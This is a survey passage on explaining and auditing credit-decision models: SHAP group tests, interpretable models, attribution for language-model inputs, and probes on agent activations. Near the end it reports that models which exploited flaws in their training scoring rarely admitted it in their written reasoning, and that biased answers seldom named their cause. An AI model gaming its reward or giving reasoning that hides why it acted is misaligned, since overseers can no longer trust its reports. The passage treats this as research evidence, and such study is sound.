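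Lenders still have reasons to test outcomes. Consumer Reports' *The Consumer Finance AI Standard* notes that disparate impact still applies under the Fair Housing Act and a growing number of state laws. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* adds that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading. Better Markets wants Congress to write disparate-impact analysis into law. It argues that AI models discriminate largely through data that looks neutral, and that comparing outcomes is often the only way to detect this.

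### Comparing the scores of whole groups

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes comparing the distributions of SHAP scores between groups instead of examining one person's scores. The method trains a second model, the Equal Treatment Inspector, to predict people's protected characteristic from their SHAP scores alone. If it predicts better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the original model treats the groups differently.

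Attribution scores can reveal differences that approval rates hide. Suppose a model's formula is 10 + 20M + 20D, where M is a missed payment and D is high debt. Half the applicants are in group A, and all of them have a missed payment and low debt. The other half are in group B, and all of them have high debt and no missed payment.

| Group | Output | SHAP score for M | SHAP score for D |
|---|---|---|---|
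| A | 30 | +10 | −10 |
| B | 30 | −10 | +10 |

Both groups get the same output, so the lender approves them at the same rate, but the inspector can still identify everyone's group from the scores. If the scores are complete and exact, two groups with the same distribution of score lists must also have the same distribution of outputs, because each list adds up to the output minus a constant. Ferrara's test is therefore stricter than comparing outputs.

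It may be too strict for a legal audit. The formula adds 20 points for a missed payment whoever the applicant is, and the inspector succeeds only because the two groups' financial records differ. In real data, groups nearly always differ in some feature that a credit model uses, so with enough applicants the inspector would often beat chance. Ferrara criticises simple comparisons of outcomes for flagging gaps that a legitimate feature, such as education, could explain, but the inspector has the same problem. Another method in the thesis, CONDOR, addresses this by testing whether group membership is still associated with a ranking after accounting for the relevant features.

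Sample size matters for all of these tests. The four-fifths rule, a common rule of thumb, flags a group's approval rate if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Ferrara warns that fixed thresholds like this one produce false alarms in small groups and miss real gaps in large ones.

Suppose a lender approves 80% of its main group and 12 of the 20 people in a smaller group. The ratio of the approval rates is 0.75, which fails the rule. But with only 20 people, the smaller group's underlying approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. If each group instead has 2,000 people and the rates are 80% and 70%, the ratio is 0.88, which passes, although chance would almost never produce so large a gap. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that adapt to the size of the group.

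An auditor also needs to know who belongs to which group. Outside mortgages, US lenders generally can't ask consumers about their race, so auditors often have to estimate it from names and addresses. Errors in those estimates affect the inspector as much as they affect a comparison of approval rates.

SHAP scores are probably most useful after an outcome test has found a gap between groups. Each person's scores add up to the model's output for that person minus the average output, so the gap between two groups' average outputs equals the sum of the gaps in their average scores. Suppose the model estimates an average default risk of 16% for one group and 11% for another. Debt might add 3 percentage points to the gap and district 2.5, while income reduces it by 0.5.

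That breakdown gives the auditor something to test, though it depends on the version of SHAP and doesn't show that using the district is unlawful. The lender can retrain the model without the district and compare its accuracy and the gap between the groups with the original model's. If the gap falls to 3 points and accuracy barely changes, the lender will struggle to justify keeping the district in the model.

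## Interpretable models, and the case of language models

An auditor who can read a model doesn't need attribution scores to find out whether it uses an applicant's district. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations making such decisions should build models people can read, instead of attaching explanations to models they can't. The argument, which a journal published in 2019, has four premises:

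- An explanation can't match a black-box model perfectly. If it did, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original.
- Nobody can rely on an imperfect explanation in a particular case. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the reader can't tell when.
- When the data form a table and the features have clear meanings, a readable model is usually about as accurate as a black box.
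- Building a readable model takes more work, but in high-stakes settings a flawed model costs more.

The first premise assumes that an explanation is a second model that approximates the original, so, like Leonelli's objection, it fits LIME better than exact SHAP. Rudin also suggests calling the results of many explanation methods "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. That seems right for SHAP, since a summary can be correct and still leave out what the reader needs.

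For the third premise, Rudin draws on a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid. Different algorithms performed within 1% of one another on the same data. Interpreting the results helped the team find errors in the data, and fixing those errors significantly improved the predictions.

Another example is COMPAS, a commercial tool with a secret formula that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as three rules that predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. COMPAS needs over 130 inputs, so if staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

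Rudin suggests a rule for certain high-stakes decisions that would bar black boxes when an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey Rudin co-wrote, restates the rule so that the deployer has to prove no such model exists. That is close to impossible, since failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Rudin's weaker proposal would make organisations report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This would be easier to enforce and would still show when a black box is unnecessary.

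### How much accuracy a readable model loses

The explainable boosting machine (EBM), developed at Microsoft Research, gives each feature its own curve and adds up the curves' values. It learns the curves from many small trees that each use one feature, and it can add terms for pairs of features. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) points out that the explanation of each prediction is exact because the prediction is the sum of the contributions.

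The lender's formula, 10 + 30M + 10D + 20MD, has this form. An EBM can show the 20 joint points as a separate item, whereas SHAP divides them between the missed payment and the debt. How to split the points is still partly a choice, because the same formula can also be written as 5 + 40M + 20D + 20(M − ½)(D − ½), which gives the missed payment 40 points instead of 30. But either version describes the whole model, so a reader can use it to work out the effect of any change.

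The table compares readable models with black boxes on two measures. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case, such as a defaulter, above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5. PR-AUC summarises what share of the cases a model flags are positive as it flags more of them. On this measure, random guessing scores the share of positive cases in the data.

| Task | Measure | Readable model | Black-box model |
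|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, tested on 2015–2018 | AUC | EBM 0.674, logistic regression 0.665 | XGBoost 0.669 |
| Loans from 2007–2011 | PR-AUC | Logistic regression 0.27 | XGBoost 0.38 |
| Online payments | PR-AUC | Logistic regression 0.17 | XGBoost 0.47, graph network 0.63 |
| Emergency triage | AUC | Logistic regression | XGBoost, 0.015 higher |
| Cardiovascular diagnosis | AUC | Logistic regression | XGBoost, 0.018 higher |

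Both loan studies used LendingClub data but reached different results. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, found the EBM slightly ahead of XGBoost. They didn't tune the models extensively, so this shows only that the EBM was no worse. They also used SHAP to pick the most important of 87 features, and ten were enough to keep nearly all the accuracy.

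Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, found that logistic regression performed much worse than XGBoost. They split the loans at random, while Schwartz and colleagues trained on earlier loans and tested on later ones. A random split may favour a flexible model, which can pick up patterns specific to a period.

The largest gap in accuracy is in fraud detection. For every 1,000 frauds in Uddin and Aziz's test, logistic regression caught 355 and raised about 945 false alarms, while XGBoost caught 395 with about 250 false alarms. A graph neural network, which also uses links between payments that share a card or merchant, caught 524 with about 220. A bank is unlikely to give up that much accuracy for readability. But logistic regression is a weak representative of readable models because it is limited to straight-line relationships,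 and the study didn't include an EBM. *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with an Optimized Explainable Boosting Machine* (2026) applies one to card fraud and describes EBMs as comparable in accuracy to XGBoost.

The performance gaps in the clinical studies are small. The difference was not statistically significant in *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes*, but it was in *Optimizing cardiovascular disease diagnosis through machine learning models integrating oxidized low-density lipoprotein*. In *Real-world risk stratification for coronary heart disease*, a linear lasso model performed comparably to XGBoost, but the researchers chose XGBoost, partly because SHAP could explain its individual predictions. A linear model doesn't need SHAP for that, so their choice is an example of the practice Rudin objects to.

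Broader benchmarks give mixed support. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 comparison of 41 credit classifiers in which ensembles gained 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found EBMs among the best at predicting quantities, which is a different task from classifying applicants as good or bad risks. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), EBMs also predicted quantities better than XGBoost, but the foundation model TabPFN beat both. *TabTune* (2025) reports that foundation models like TabPFN are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. An EBM that matches XGBoost may therefore still be less accurate than the best black box.

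### What switching would save and cost

An EBM computes each feature's contribution as part of making a prediction, so explaining the prediction takes no extra runs. In Tolay's tests, replacing the random forest with an EBM would have saved 140 milliseconds of TreeSHAP computation per case, but replacing XGBoost would have saved only 0.3 milliseconds. A bank that already uses XGBoost would benefit more from easier auditing, because an EBM's explanations need no background data, SHAP version or random seed that an auditor might question.

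People can still misread a readable model. Schwartz and colleagues thought their EBM's term for loan size and income contradicted basic financial reasoning, because it raised the risk for people with small loans and high salaries. But the term only adjusts the risk given by the separate curves for loan size and income, which both looked sensible, so these applicants' total risk could still be low. If the researchers misread their own model, a loan officer could too. Leaving out such terms would have made little difference to accuracy, since adding nine of them improved the F1 score, another measure of accuracy, by at most 0.4%.

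Correlated features cause a similar problem. Suppose high debt and high monthly repayments nearly always go together, and a model adds 30 points to a borrower's risk score for the debt and subtracts 10 for the repayments. Almost everyone with either feature has both, so they get a net 20 points, which may be accurate. A reader who looks at the −10 alone could conclude that high repayments make borrowers safer, though the data contain too few borrowers with only one of the features to test that.

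Replacing a validated model also means validating the new one, rewriting the reason codes and giving some customers different decisions. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed 20 finance professionals for *Trade-offs in Financial AI* and argue that the choice of model also depends on regulation, budgets and speed. Rudin accepts that many organisations lack analysts who can build interpretable models. A bank that buys its model from a supplier may have no model of its own to replace.

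The case for a readable model is therefore strongest when a firm is about to build or rebuild one. Training an EBM on the same data takes little work compared with defending a black box for years, and it lets the firm measure how much accuracy it would give up.

### When the features are words

No interpretable model can match a language model at understanding a letter. Suppose a bank uses a language model to read letters from borrowers in difficulty and decide which ones need a specialist. Rudin's rule would allow this because it bans black boxes only where an equally good interpretable model exists, but the bank still has to explain the decisions.

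SHAP and LIME can treat each word, sentence or document as a feature, and they usually replace it with a marker for missing text. Both methods need the model's output as a number. If the model sorts letters into two groups, the number can be its score for one group. If it writes an answer, researchers often use the probability of the original answer given the altered letter. The attribution scores then apply only to that exact wording, so an answer with the same meaning in different words can count as a change.

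Words depend on one another much more than the columns of a loan application do. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose a model scores the full sentence +4, the sentence with only "never" hidden −2, and the sentence with only "fails" hidden or both words hidden 0. SHAP gives "never" +3 and "fails" +1, although "fails" makes the sentence negative without "never". A method that also scores combinations would give −2 to "fails", 0 to "never" and +6 to the pair.

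### How many calls it takes

Each altered text requires another call to the language model. Exact SHAP is infeasible for a 300-word letter, which has 2^300 coalitions. KernelSHAP's default sample would take 2,648 calls, and LIME's would take 5,000. If each call takes one second and the calls run one after another, KernelSHAP would need 44 minutes for one letter and LIME would need 83. Running the calls in parallel would be faster but would cost the same.

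Scoring combinations is even harder, since 100 words have about 79 million combinations of up to five. SPEX avoids checking them all by assuming that only a few matter. It uses an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering a message from a noisy signal, to choose which words to hide in each run. Each important combination leaves its own pattern across the runs, which SPEX decodes to identify the combination. SPEX works for about 1,000 features, whereas earlier methods for scoring combinations could handle only about 20.

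SPEX still needs about 20,000 calls to the language model for 100 features. When a combination of three words matters, the pairs within it usually matter too, and *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses this further regularity to cut the number of calls roughly tenfold. Boosted trees learn such patterns well, so ProxySPEX trains them to predict the model's output from which words are hidden, then extracts the important combinations from the trees.

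For n features, the researchers tested ProxySPEX with between 2 and 8 times n × log₂(n) model calls. By that formula, a 300-word letter would take about 4,900 to 19,700 calls if each word is a feature, but only about 170 to 690 if each of its 20 sentences is a feature. The choice of unit can therefore reduce the number of calls more than the choice of method. Sentences also suit many readers, because a specialist who needs to know why the model flagged a letter can probably use a sentence more easily than scattered words.

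ProxySPEX predicted the model's output for randomly altered texts about 15% to 25% better than a lasso regression that scored features separately. Butler and colleagues note that SHAP did worse than a constant guess on a similar test. That test is harsh on SHAP, which only has to match the model's output for the full text and the empty one. ProxySPEX's explanations needed about 200 terms to keep their accuracy, far more than a customer could read.

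*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor, ProxySHAP, which computes exact scores for the trees and then uses the trees' errors to correct those scores. It had lower errors than earlier methods across 54 datasets. The correction reliably improves scores for single features but can worsen scores for combinations of features, so the researchers recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features.

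These methods make attribution practical for a disputed letter or a sample of decisions. They still test the model on unrealistic inputs, because a letter with half its words hidden is unlike anything a customer would send.

### Whether current methods can meet financial rules

Guo, Wu and Yiu compare explanation methods with six regulatory frameworks in *Current XAI Methods Cannot Satisfy Financial AI Explainability Requirements*, a position paper at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. They conclude that none of the methods is adequate for financial systems built on language models. They object that exact SHAP is infeasible at the level of word fragments and that LIME's rankings vary between runs on identical inputs. They describe current practice as "regulatory compliance theater" and call for either major advances in interpretability or limits on deployment.

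They also reject a language model's own explanations of its answers. In controlled experiments, only 1 of 426 biased answers mentioned the feature that had biased it. Models that had learned to exploit flaws in how their training was scored mentioned doing so in their written reasoning less than 2% of the time.

This last evidence is the strongest. These figures show that a bank can't treat a model's written reasoning as the reason behind its decision, a mistake the bank might easily make. The objections to SHAP and LIME are weaker, because a bank can use sampled scores instead of exact ones and reduce LIME's variation by using more altered copies of the input. The legal conclusion also seems too strong. The main EU and US rules don't prescribe a method, and a bank can test a specific claim by changing one fact in the letter and running the model several times. US lending law requires that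 the reasons given to a refused applicant be the factors the model actually used, which is much harder to show.

Guo and colleagues consider six counterarguments, including hybrid architectures and outcome-based regulation. In one kind of hybrid, a language model would extract facts such as income from a document, and a readable model would make the decision. This is the most promising counterargument for lending because an employee can check each fact against the document, but it doesn't help when the task is to judge the document as a whole. Regulating outcomes would catch high error rates or gaps between groups, but an applicant still wouldn't learn why the bank refused her. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published response to the paper.

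### Language models as explainers

Banks can also use language models to explain other models. Geng and colleagues gave three language models 500 LendingClub cases, along with the features ranked by SHAP for XGBoost or by coefficients for logistic regression, and asked them to return the ranking. The language models made one mistake in 3,000 runs, changing "Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months" in a feature's name. This shows that they could copy a list, but the test asked only for feature names, so it didn't show whether they could turn a ranking into accurate prose.

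Without the ranking, the language models had to name the four most important features using the applicant's data, the predicted risk and the outcome. The table shows how many of SHAP's top four features for XGBoost they named.

| Language model | No examples | Two examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 21% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 20% |

Picking four of the 24 features at random would find 17% of the right ones on average. Without examples, Gemini did worse than that and the other language models did little better. They could not run XGBoost, so they could only guess from general knowledge about lending. A more capable model would face the same limit unless it could run the credit model or compute the SHAP scores. Geng and colleagues conclude that language models should present the scores from a formal method, not replace the method, and their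 results support this.

### Reading a model's internal signals

Two researchers at Barclays have tried looking inside the model instead of relying on its inputs and outputs. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) applies this approach to credit risk, bias and false statements. A later paper with the same main title (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) extends it to AI agents, which can take actions such as looking up an account or sending a message.

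Just before each action, the method records the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. A separate network called a sparse autoencoder breaks them down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Simple classifiers called probes use those features to predict whether the agent needs a tool and how risky its next action is.

The tool probe was right 75.3% of the time for GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about half the time for guessing. In a replay of 760 tasks, the GPT-OSS agent failed to use a tool in 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about three-quarters of those failures. Such flags could be a useful warning before an agent acts, although the probe also raises false alarms.

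The risk probe was 90.3% accurate for GPT-OSS, but about 89% of the actions were low-risk, so labelling every action "low" would have been nearly as accurate. The probe correctly identified 49 of the 69 high-risk actions.

A reviewer couldn't yet use the internal features as reasons. The features most associated with needing a tool have labels such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language". Tatsat and Shater found that removing ten of them changed the GPT-OSS probe's answer in four of ten cases, but this shows what the probe relies on, not what causes the agent to act. Probes that used the raw activations were more accurate on the main test data, but the researchers accepted lower accuracy to get features people can inspect. The method also requires access to the model's activations, so a bank that can only send text to a supplier's model and read the replies can't use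 it.
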